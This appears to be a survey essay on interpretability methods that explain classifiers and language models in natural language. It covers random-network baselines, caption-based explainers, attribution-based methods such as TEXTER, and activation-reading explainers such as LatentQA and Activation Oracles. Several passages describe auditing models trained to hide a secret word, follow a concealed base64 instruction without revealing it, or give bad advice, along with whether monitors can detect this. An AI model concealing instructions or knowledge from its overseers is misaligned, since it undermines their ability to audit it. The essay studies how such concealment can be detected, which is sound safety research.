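A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that interpretability methods still produce plausible explanations of such networks.

The title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

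Méloux and colleagues found a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. This is likely because different words produce different activations even in a random network, so the activations retain some information about the text and the probe can learn which patterns go with praise.

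Researchers have published examples of similar problems with other methods. Saliency maps can look sensible even after a network's weights have been randomised, and sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. Searches for circuits, which test parts of a network by intervention, can also find explanations in random networks. Intervention alone does not prevent the problem, because a random network's output also depends on its activations.

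The test that Méloux and colleagues propose compares the trained network with randomised copies of itself. A researcher chooses a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The same method then produces a score for each of B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

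With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy matches the trained network, it rises to 2/21, or 0.095, so a finding is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the trained network beats every copy.

Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 20 random copies in three experiments. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another language model, and the final layers differed significantly from the copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the copies on reviews grew in later layers, and a test with 1,000 sentences and 20 copies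 could miss a modest effect.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". If a probe is more accurate on the trained classifier than on a random network, training has made some information easier to read, but the classifier might still ignore it. Méloux and colleagues trace the deeper problem to questions that the data cannot settle because several incompatible explanations fit equally well. They consider natural-language explanations especially prone to this, since an unlimited number of plausible stories can fit a decision.

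### Describing what a frozen classifier has stored

Like *DeViL*, *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) trains only a small translator between an existing classifier and a ready-made language model. The classifier is a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches. Its last layer before the labels produces 577 vectors of 768 numbers for each picture. The translator, a three-layer network, converts these vectors into input for the language model, which then writes a sentence. Training on about 14 million captioned pictures adjusts the translator so that the language model gives a high probability to each caption's words.

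One generated sentence might contain an accidental error, so TExplain samples 1,000 sentences for each picture, each 20 to 30 words long. It discards the rare words and presents the most frequent ones as a word cloud, with more frequent words shown larger. Taghanaki and colleagues reason that invented details should vary from sentence to sentence and so be discarded as rare. This removes random errors but not systematic ones. If the language model tends to write "beach" whenever the input suggests the sea, "beach" will appear in most of the 1,000 sentences. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks for biases that come from the language model.

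TExplain tests the role of backgrounds with images in which a piece of the background covers the main object. For some pictures of steam locomotives, the classifier gave the same label with the locomotive hidden, and the word clouds included "smoke", "train" and "track". For the category "fish", "water" was more prominent than the fish. Because the object was hidden, these results show that the background was enough for the classifier's label in those pictures. But all the examples presented kept the same label, and a good caption of a steam locomotive would mention smoke and tracks whether or not the classifier relied on them. A stronger test would also include pictures where hiding the locomotive changes the label, and check whether the background words become less common.

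The Waterbirds results have a similar limitation. In the word clouds for training images of waterbirds, "water" was more prominent than "bird". For the test images, the two were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" appeared. Taghanaki and colleagues correctly interpret this as a shift in the classifier's features. But the test set has many more waterbirds on land, so word clouds that simply described the photographs would change in the same way.

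They also used the words to improve a classifier. They selected the training images whose most frequent word was something other than "bird", between a quarter and a third of the total, and covered the region that matched that word. They then trained the classifier further on these images. Average accuracy over three runs on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. Covering random parts of the images raised it to 91.7%, and an earlier method that covers part of every image raised it to 95.2%. The results varied widely between runs, by about eight points for the original classifier, so the ranking is uncertain. TExplain seems useful for finding images with a dominant background, although an ordinary captioning system might have found many of them.

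Taghanaki and colleagues also ran what they call a test of faithfulness on Stable Diffusion, which is an image generator, not a classifier. They applied TExplain to the internal vectors from which Stable Diffusion produces a picture, then compared TExplain's text with captions that another model, BLIP, wrote for the finished picture. Across 26 categories, the average cosine similarity between vector representations of the two texts was 0.845, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

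This result shows that TExplain can recover much of a picture's content from a vector that must contain it. The score therefore measures decodability, and for a classifier, it would be just as high if the classifier ignored everything that TExplain mentioned. Even as a measure of decodability, 0.845 is hard to interpret because Taghanaki and colleagues give no score for mismatched texts, such as descriptions of kitchens compared with captions of buses.

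*DeViL* also learns from captions, about three million from the web, but it can describe a single position in a single layer. Captions describe whole pictures, so training uses the average activation over all positions. Training also randomly leaves out some positions and layers to prepare the translator for partial inputs. When given only the last layer, the translator trained this way scored 75.9 on CIDEr, compared with 4.7 for a version trained without leaving anything out.

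For one position in a photograph, DeViL described a late layer of a ResNet as "pizza on a wooden table" and an earlier layer as "a plate of food at the table". This fits other evidence that later layers distinguish finer categories. Comparing layers this way could help a developer find where in a network a distinction becomes readable. However, DeViL doesn't receive the classifier's label or the weights that produce it. If the network were classifying the photograph as a restaurant or a kitchen, DeViL could report the pizza without indicating whether it affected the classification.

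Text-To-Concept, another 2023 method, does without sentences. As Yamauchi and colleagues describe it, the method learns a simple mapping from a classifier's features to those of CLIP, the image-and-text model. The mapping Wf(x) + b should come as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same image:

minimise the average of ‖W f(x) + b − CLIP(x)‖²

The method then returns the phrases closest to the mapped features. These features cover the whole image, so large objects tend to dominate. This method returned "cushions" for the photograph of a cat.

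### Choosing what mattered before describing it

An alternative is to estimate which activations drove the decision and describe only those. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019), in *FLEX*, illustrate the need for this with a photograph of a Cardinal, a red bird that people recognise by the black patch on its face. A classifier gave the label "Cardinal" a probability of 0.96, which fell to 0.77 when the researchers covered the patch and to 0.67 when they covered the crown instead. The classifier relied more on the crown than on the patch, so a typical human explanation, which would cite the patch, would have been misleading.

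Their system, FLEX, works with feature maps, which record how strongly one pattern detector responds at each position. It estimates a map's importance for label c from the gradient:

α = (1/Z) Σ ∂y_c/∂a

Here y_c is the label's score, a is one activation in the map, and Z is the number of activations in it. The formula gives the average effect on the score of slightly increasing an activation in the map. In each layer, FLEX keeps the most important maps, up to 80% of the total importance.

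FLEX then finds a word for each map by counting how often the two occur together:

score(word, map) = 2 × times together / (times the word occurs + times the map occurs)

If "red" occurs with 100 images, a map is important for 80, and both are true of 60, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. Each map gets the word with the highest score. For the Cardinal, this produced "red" and "crown". An LSTM then writes the sentence from features weighted by importance. Its training adds a reward for using relevant words.

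The words are the weak point, because they come from the same human descriptions of birds that Barratt used, which leave out backgrounds. A map that responded to water would probably get the name of some feature common among waterbirds. Besides words for the important maps, FLEX also rewards words from the human description of the image and from other descriptions of the species, which encourages it to mention the Cardinal's black patch as well.

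Wickramanayake and colleagues measured whether the sentences mentioned the body part that mattered most to the classifier. FLEX scored 17.9 out of 100, the 2016 system of Hendricks and colleagues scored 15.7, and a version of FLEX without weighting or the extra reward scored 13.7. The gains are small, and the test favours FLEX because it identifies the important body part with Grad-CAM, which uses the same kind of gradient as FLEX.

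The researchers also examined misclassified birds. When the classifier mistook a Fox Sparrow for a Sage Thrasher, FLEX's explanation included a speckled belly and breast and a short pointy bill, which both species have. For 70.5% of the misclassified images, every feature in the explanation belonged to both the correct and predicted species, though a vague sentence about wings and a bill would also meet this standard. The shared features may well have caused the confusion, but the researchers did not cover them to see whether the mistake disappeared.

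Wojciechowski and colleagues' 2024 system uses no human explanations. It finds the ten most influential units by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the winning label's score and works backwards, dividing it among the units of each layer. Another system, MILAN, finds the training images that activate each unit most strongly and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. The 2024 system adds where in the photograph each unit was active, and GPT-4 then writes the paragraph. For a photograph labelled "lakeside", the paragraph mentioned water in the lower half and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half.

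Besides the test in which people switched off units, Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to cover the parts of the photograph that an explanation mentioned, up to half of its area. The label changed for 88% of images with their explanations, compared with 60% with NLX-GPT's and 50% with a captioning system's. Their explanations may have done better partly because they give locations, such as "bottom-right corner", which make it easier to know what to cover.

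GPT-4 invents relatively little in the last step. Annotators who compared its paragraphs with the lists behind them found unsupported information in 8% of paragraphs and omissions in 44%. Some omissions were intended, because GPT-4 was told to summarise. The comparison doesn't test whether the lists were correct, and Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that both relevance propagation and MILAN sometimes make mistakes.

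### TEXTER step by step

TEXTER, from 2025, also begins by estimating contributions, but it uses integrated gradients. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the actual activations, this method starts from a baseline, here a vector of zeros, and moves to the actual activations in M equal steps. It measures the gradient at every step. The contribution of unit j to label c is

s_j = (z_j − z′_j) × (1/M) Σ ∂F_c(z′ + (m/M)(z − z′)) / ∂z_j

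Here z is the vector of activations, z′ is the baseline, F_c turns activations into the score for label c, and the sum runs over the steps m = 1 to M. Yamauchi and colleagues use 100 steps.

A small example shows why the path matters. Suppose z₁ is 1 for a waterbird's beak, z₂ is 1 for water in the background, and the score for "waterbird" is z₁ + z₂, capped at 1. For a grebe on a lake, both cues are 1. A tiny change to either leaves the score at its cap, so the ordinary gradient is 0 for both, as if neither mattered. Along the path from zero, each cue raises the score during the first half and has no effect during the second. Integrated gradients therefore give each cue a contribution of about 0.5, adding up to the whole score.

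If only a linear output layer follows, as in the last step of a ResNet, the gradient is constant along the path, so each contribution is the activation times its weight.

TEXTER takes the six units with the highest contributions and generates a "concept image" that activates them as strongly as possible. It starts from an artificial image and adjusts it 512 times, keeping its mix of fine and coarse detail similar to that of natural photographs. The classifier then processes the concept image, and a mapping like the one in Text-To-Concept translates the resulting features for CLIP. TEXTER ranks the candidate phrases by their similarity to the translated features. This is how it arrived at "whisker spots" for the photograph of the cat.

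In vision transformers, a single unit often helps represent many things, so selecting six units does not isolate much. TEXTER therefore passes the features through a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many entries as the original vector. It keeps the largest 10% of the entries, sets the others to zero, and selects six entries instead of six units.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked the concept images by giving them to the same classifiers and counting how often the classifiers returned the original label. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The DINO networks in the table learned their features without labels.

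| Classifier | Original label returned, without sparse autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO vision transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The autoencoder makes the method workable for vision transformers, raising the ordinary one's score from 0.11 to 0.99, but it worsens the results for all three ResNets. A high score shows that the selected entries are enough to produce the label when an image activates them strongly, but not that they decided the label of the original photograph. For the ordinary vision transformer, the concept image and the photograph nearly always received the same top label, but the network's scores across all labels had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between the two images.

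### How TEXTER's phrases compare

Yamauchi and colleagues compared TEXTER with Text-To-Concept on photographs that contain several objects. For the label "person", Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". For "TV monitor", TEXTER returned a description of a flat screen, while Text-To-Concept returned "reclining feature", which belongs to a chair.

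TEXTER also scored better on how well its phrases matched the concept images. This is weak evidence, because TEXTER makes the concept images and chooses its phrases to match them. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs, Text-To-Concept scored better for all five classifiers. They expected this, because Text-To-Concept describes the whole image.

Some examples suggest that TEXTER responds to differences between classifiers. For the same photograph of a goldfish, it returned "bright orange coloration" for the two ordinary ResNets and "glass aquarium" for the DINO vision transformer. Replacing the aquarium with another background would show whether only the vision transformer depended on it.

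TEXTER can also explain a label that the classifier did not choose. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a water snake "stick insect". For "water snake", TEXTER returned "slithering through vegetation". For "stick insect", it returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. The inference is reasonable, but anyone describing a typical stick insect would also mention slender antennae. Removing the twigs from the photograph would test the inference directly.

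### Errors that selection leaves in place

Methods for estimating contributions can disagree, as in the example where either the beak or the water was enough. The ordinary gradient assigns each cue 0, while integrated gradients assign each 0.5. Removing only the water leaves the score unchanged, but removing both cues reduces it to 0. These results are all correct, but they measure different things. An explanation such as "because of the beak and the water" omits that either cue would have been enough, so a reader might wrongly expect the label to change if the same bird were in a forest.

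The selected units also need names. MILAN bases a unit's name on the images that activate it most, and TEXTER bases the name of a group of units on an image made to activate them strongly. In an ordinary photograph, the same units may be responding more weakly to something else, which the name would not describe. The skin-lesion classifier described by Le and colleagues may have had units that responded to the lesion in some photographs and to a coloured patch in others.

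Choosing the phrase can also introduce an error. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) argues that faithfulness is hard to guarantee in TEXTER because it relies on similarity in CLIP's space. The paper's own method, FaithTrace, scores a concept's influence on the prediction with a directional derivative, which measures how quickly the label's score changes as the features move in the direction of the concept. This ties the choice of phrase more closely to the classifier. The paper also criticises earlier methods for explaining the label "brambling", a small finch, with "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", because these fit many birds. Those explanations could still be faithful, since a classifier could have learned to recognise bramblings partly by the seeds around them.

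TEXTER also depends on its list of candidate phrases. GPT-3.5 writes about 100 of them for the predicted label without seeing the photograph, and Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images, writes about 30 more from the photograph and label together. Both are prompted for features that help distinguish the object, including its surroundings. If a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, both models would probably omit the tag, and TEXTER would return the closest phrases on its list. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating uniformly low similarities as a sign that the list lacks the right phrase.

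One experiment indicates how much the list contributes. The researchers used another model to find the region of the photograph that matched each phrase, then added the regions to a blank image and measured the classifier's score for the label. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases scored 0.490, and phrases drawn at random from the same list scored 0.482. The gap was larger for some other classifiers, up to 0.549 against 0.508, and TEXTER also did better when the researchers deleted the regions instead. Selecting phrases therefore helps, but random phrases do nearly as well on this test because other models had already written them to suit the label.

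## Explanations that come from the explainer's own knowledge

TEXTER takes its candidate phrases from language models that never receive the classifier's activations. In many recent systems, a language model is the explainer itself. It can answer almost any question about the activations it receives, whereas InterpNET's LSTM, which learned its English from sentences about birds, could describe little besides features such as crowns and bellies. But the language model has also learned enough about the world to answer many questions without the activations.

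### Asking questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and fine-tuned a language model, the explainer, on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations come from artificial conversations that begin with a system prompt, an instruction telling an assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, or to work under some constraint. The target model processes each conversation, and the explainer receives the resulting activations with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Some examples include only the activations from the user's message and the assistant's reply, so the explainer has to infer the instruction from its effects.

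The researchers know the right answer from writing the instruction, not from examining what the target model did with it. The 2026 conference version of *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for one activation vector from the target's layer 18. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's vector v to the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder:

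h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1), or (3, 9). A shorter vector in the same direction, such as (0, 2), would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. The scaling lets one oracle read vectors from different layers without further adjustment. The oracle then processes the changed activations as usual and writes an answer.

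Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, taken from LatentQA;
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as "Is this statement true?";
- text prediction, where the oracle reads the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

Text prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. But the correct answers to these tasks don't depend on what the target model relied on. The correct answer to "Is this statement true?" comes from the dataset, even if the target model represents the statement as false. An oracle could therefore do well by recovering the text and judging it for itself, much like the human simulator Christiano and colleagues describe.

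### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the original target model, then applied it to copies of that model that had been trained further, to see whether the oracle could report what a copy had learned.

In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "cloud", without using it. The word appears neither in the prompt nor in the copy's extra training data. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that reads a model's internals was right 4% of the time. If all the copies received the same prompts, an explainer that ignored the activations would give the same answers for every copy, so with one guess per prompt it would average at most 5%. The oracle therefore probably got some of the words from the activations.

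Another test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's language models, that follows an instruction written in base64 without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction is in the prompt, where anyone could read it by decoding the base64. In the third test, the secret was the user's gender. The best method that needs no access to activations was to have the model continue a user message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracles did at least as well as this method on two of the three tests.

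An oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying the subject of the extra training. The program scored about the same when it used an earlier method that needs separate tuning for each task.

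Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. A user therefore can't tell from the wording whether an answer came from the activations.

### The same answers without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines the benchmarks that earlier papers used to show that explainers work. In a typical item, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the explainer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. If the explainer answers "dollar", it may have found the currency in the activations, or it may have found only the country and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

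They tested Pan and colleagues' trained explainer and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation vector into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. They ran both methods on two language models with eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, with no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question about currencies, foods, athletes, products and stars.

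| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA explainer, activations only | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, activations only | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained explainer did not beat the baseline on average. It did better on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 for Llama), and worse on others, such as which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

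The explainer never received the text, so it must have extracted at least the subject of the question from the activations. But a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that it extracted anything about the target model beyond that model's input.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also tested whether recovering the input text would be enough to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer-15 activations, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. With the activations for every token, the reconstructions were almost word for word (BLEU 95), and the answers based on them averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA explainer's. With a single vector, as in Patchscopes, the reconstructions were poor (BLEU 13 at best), but the answers still matched or beat Patchscopes on about half of the question types.

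The wording of the question could also supply the answer. For a text about a New Zealand coin, the researchers added to the question that the currency "must be" the shekel. The LatentQA explainer output, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel."

### Setting the explainer's knowledge against the target's

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether explainers report the target model's knowledge or their own by teaching a target facts that its explainer had never learned. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game, and trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. The explainer received the target's activations for "My name is" followed by the person's name, and had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of" that person.

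The facts came in three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket, which a language model might guess from the name. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball, which nobody could guess.

The next table shows the LatentQA explainer's scores for Llama. The last two columns are for a target that had learned the shuffled facts but had never been taught the plausible ones. The first of these columns shows how well the explainer's answers matched the shuffled facts, and the second shows how well they matched the plausible ones.

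| Question | Target taught plausible facts | Target taught shuffled facts | Same shuffled target, scored against plausible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the explainer still tended to give the country his name suggests. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues conclude that such answers come from the explainer's own knowledge. But the target also began as an ordinary Llama, and its activations may still have linked the name with Pakistan after it was trained on the shuffled facts. The explainer could then have been reporting that older association from the activations instead of the one the researchers had added.

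Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled facts, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but it produces one answer for each layer of the explainer and is marked correct if any of them is right. When the researchers gave an ordinary Llama the same questions and the same number of attempts, but no activations, it scored 0.19 on both.

On the fantasy facts, both methods scored 0.00 on every question. Given a prompt such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", the target itself completed between 50% and 92% of these facts correctly, depending on the question. But the facts may not have been in the activations the explainer read. Processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require recalling a country, so the target may not have retrieved one from its weights. The explainer may also be unable to report something that is present, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026)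 examines in oracles.

The researchers therefore made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. A linear probe on the target's activations was right 18% to 38% of the time for people it had not seen in training. If all ten answers were equally common, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the activations probably held some of the facts. After the researchers also taught the explainer about the fantasy world, it averaged 24% accuracy across the six questions.

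They then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had learned nothing about this world, and the explainer averaged 27%. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the second test used names the explainer had learned, and with so few possible answers some guesses will be right. Still, the explainer gave answers from the fantasy world about a model that knew nothing of it, with no sign that it was describing anything other than its own training.

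Karvonen and colleagues, who knew of an earlier version of this work, built their own shuffled set with 100 invented people. For three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained explainer to about 14% with a fully trained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, accuracy was 35%. The answer can't be inferred from the prompt or the person's name, so this is further evidence that oracles can recover something the target learned in training. But the untrained explainer is a rather weak baseline, because training also teaches an oracle to give short answers of the right kind. A better control would use the same trained oracle and the same names on the original target model, which never learned the facts.

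The low scores may be partly due to the target models. Karvonen and colleagues report that the models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The researchers suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly.

### When activations can settle more than the text

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a general account of when reading activations can help. Let π stand for one run of the target model, including its weights, its input and everything it computes. Let X(π) be the part of the run that a reader sees, such as the text, some activations, or both. The statements that this evidence settles are the ones true of every run that would have produced it:

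settled(x) = ∩ { statements true of π : X(π) = x }

The symbol ∩ means that a statement has to belong to all of the sets. For example, classifiers A and B had identical activations for the grebe on the lake. A reader who sees only the photograph and the activations can tell that "The hidden layer contains 1 and 1" is true, but not whether "The beak decided the label" is true, because the second statement is true of A's run and false of B's.

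Adding the activations to the text can therefore improve a reader's performance only on statements that the activations settle and the text does not. These can include facts that the model learned in training, such as a Taboo word. On questions that the text already answers, a reader with only the activations may do worse than a reader with only the text, because activations need not preserve every detail of the input.

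A good question for testing an explainer has an answer that the text neither settles nor makes likely. Asking where Mohammad Aziz comes from would be a poor test, because his name doesn't settle the answer but does make some guesses much better than others.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out that when an explainer answers a question wrongly, nobody can tell whether it failed to read the information or lost it while answering. They therefore use two models, one that writes out the source text from a single activation vector without seeing any question, and another that answers questions using only that text. A user can then check whether the text supports the answer.

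Training rewards reconstructions that preserve the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers of the source. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this system scored 0.61 on questions about the source texts, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for Activation Oracles trained on the same data. However, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text in 28% of its outputs, which made them harder to read.

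The division makes guesses easier to spot, but the reward depends entirely on the source text. If the system wrote a Taboo model's secret word, which is not in the source, the reward would count it as an unsupported addition.

### Training on the results of experiments

The answers an explainer learns from can instead come from experiments on the target model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to minimise

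L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

Here q is a question about the target model M, and T(M, q) is the answer that an interpretability method gives when applied to M. The loss is the same cross-entropy that Barratt used, but T(M, q) can change when M changes, unlike a human sentence about a bird. Explainers for classifiers A and B would need this kind of training signal.

Li, Guo and colleagues used three methods to obtain training answers. For feature descriptions, the explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and must describe the kind of text that activates that direction, for example "city names". The answers come from an existing library of descriptions for features found by sparse autoencoders.

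For activation patching, the researchers run the target on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes and, if so, what it becomes.

For input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers remove the hint and run the target again. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is.

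The experiments compared two explainers given the same training: a copy of the target model and a different model. For features and activations, the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the different model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models swapped roles for patching and hints. All scores are out of 100.

| What the explainer describes | Trained copy of the target | Trained other model | Untrained copy |
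|---|---|---|---|
| New features, compared with library descriptions | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Whole activation vectors | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| Outcomes of activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Outcomes of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The score for whole vectors measures how well a description predicts where the vector's direction is active in other text. Training used only features, so this task also tests whether the skill carries over to whole vectors. Qwen did worse on it than an untrained copy of Llama. For patching and hints, a prediction counted as correct only if all of it was right. Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to change in about half of them.

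An explainer that was a copy of the target model also learned from fewer examples. When trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama, the copy, reached 71% of its final score for describing new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score.

Li, Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own computations. For feature descriptions, similar internal representations may be enough to explain the advantage, and a related model can share these while another model can partly learn them. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77.0 on new features, slightly above the target's own copy. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but reached 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. They also found that explainers generally did better when their activations resembled the target's.

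In the hint task, the explainer receives the question and the hint as text, with no activations from the target. A copy of the target can predict well because the same hints would sway it. The same overlap in knowledge made explainers look better than they were in the invented-people tests. It does less harm here because predictions are scored against what the target did, so an explainer that relied on different habits would lose points. But if someone later retrains the target, the copy's habits stop being a good guide, and nothing in the explainer's input would reveal the change.

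### What the explainer inherits from the experiments

An explainer trained this way learns to make the kind of claim its source method can establish. Feature descriptions describe which inputs activate a direction, so they cover what the activations store, not whether the model uses it. Patching and hint removal change the output, so explainers trained on their results learn to make claims about what the model used.

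Those claims are limited by the experiment behind them. Patching tests one replacement, such as Rome for Paris, in one block of layers. Removing one cue at a time misses cues that can substitute for each other. If either the beak or the water is enough for the label "waterbird", removing just one leaves the label unchanged, and an explainer trained on those results would learn that neither mattered.

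The explainer also learns errors in the answers it is trained on. Li, Guo and colleagues used descriptions to predict where features were active. The library's descriptions scored 43.3, and those from the trained copy of Llama scored 45.1. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the library, which the explainer seems to have partly averaged out. It could not average out a systematic error, such as consistently describing rare features too broadly.

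In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, first author of the training paper, notes that an explainer could identify "Paris" and "capital" as the important words in "Paris is the capital of" without examining any model. The questions would therefore need to be ones on which such rules of thumb fail. Li also warns that a model trained to explain itself may change during training, so that its training answers become out of date. The experiments avoid this by training a copy and leaving the target fixed, so the explaining model is no longer quite the model it explains.

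### Testing whose knowledge an answer contains

A language-model explainer should be compared with one that receives the same input and question but no activations. The comparison must be fair in other respects, as the Ministral results for the invented people show. On the plausible facts, the LatentQA explainer named every country correctly, while the input-only model scored 0.03. This gap is weak evidence that the explainer had read the target's knowledge, because the input-only model had mostly refused to answer or failed to reach an answer within the 20-token limit. When the researchers shuffled the facts, the explainer's score fell to 0.01.

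An input-only explainer should therefore have the same training in answering questions briefly. The test also needs facts encoded only in the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using inputs that the target and the explainer would answer differently, then checking whether the explainer switches to the target's answer when given the activations.

Using two targets would make the test stricter. Researchers could teach one that Mohammad Aziz is from France and the other that he is from Japan, then give both the same prompt. An explainer without activations couldn't tell the targets apart, so it could be right about at most one. If an explainer was right about both targets across many such pairs, it must have got the difference from the activations.

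For an image classifier, the input-only explainer would receive the photograph and the predicted label. The private fact could be an arbitrary learned rule. For example, one classifier might treat a small blue square in the corner as a sign of a waterbird, while another treats it as a sign of a landbird. A language model can detect the square, but general knowledge about birds would not help it guess which bird type each classifier associates with the square.

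## Testing an explanation by rebuilding the activation from it

An explainer trained on experiments on the target model can learn only about the questions researchers thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an explainer without questions or human-written reasons, as part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form, here a few paragraphs of text. The explainer describes an activation vector in English, and a second network, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that let the reconstructor produce a vector close to the original.

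The method needs no labels because the correct answer is the original activation. But training only measures how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, not whether the text is true.

### How the two networks learn

Both networks start as copies of the target model. The explainer receives one vector, h, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the target and writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector, AR(z). Training minimises

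L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, averaged over activations from a large collection of text and over the explanations that the explainer might write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error was 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

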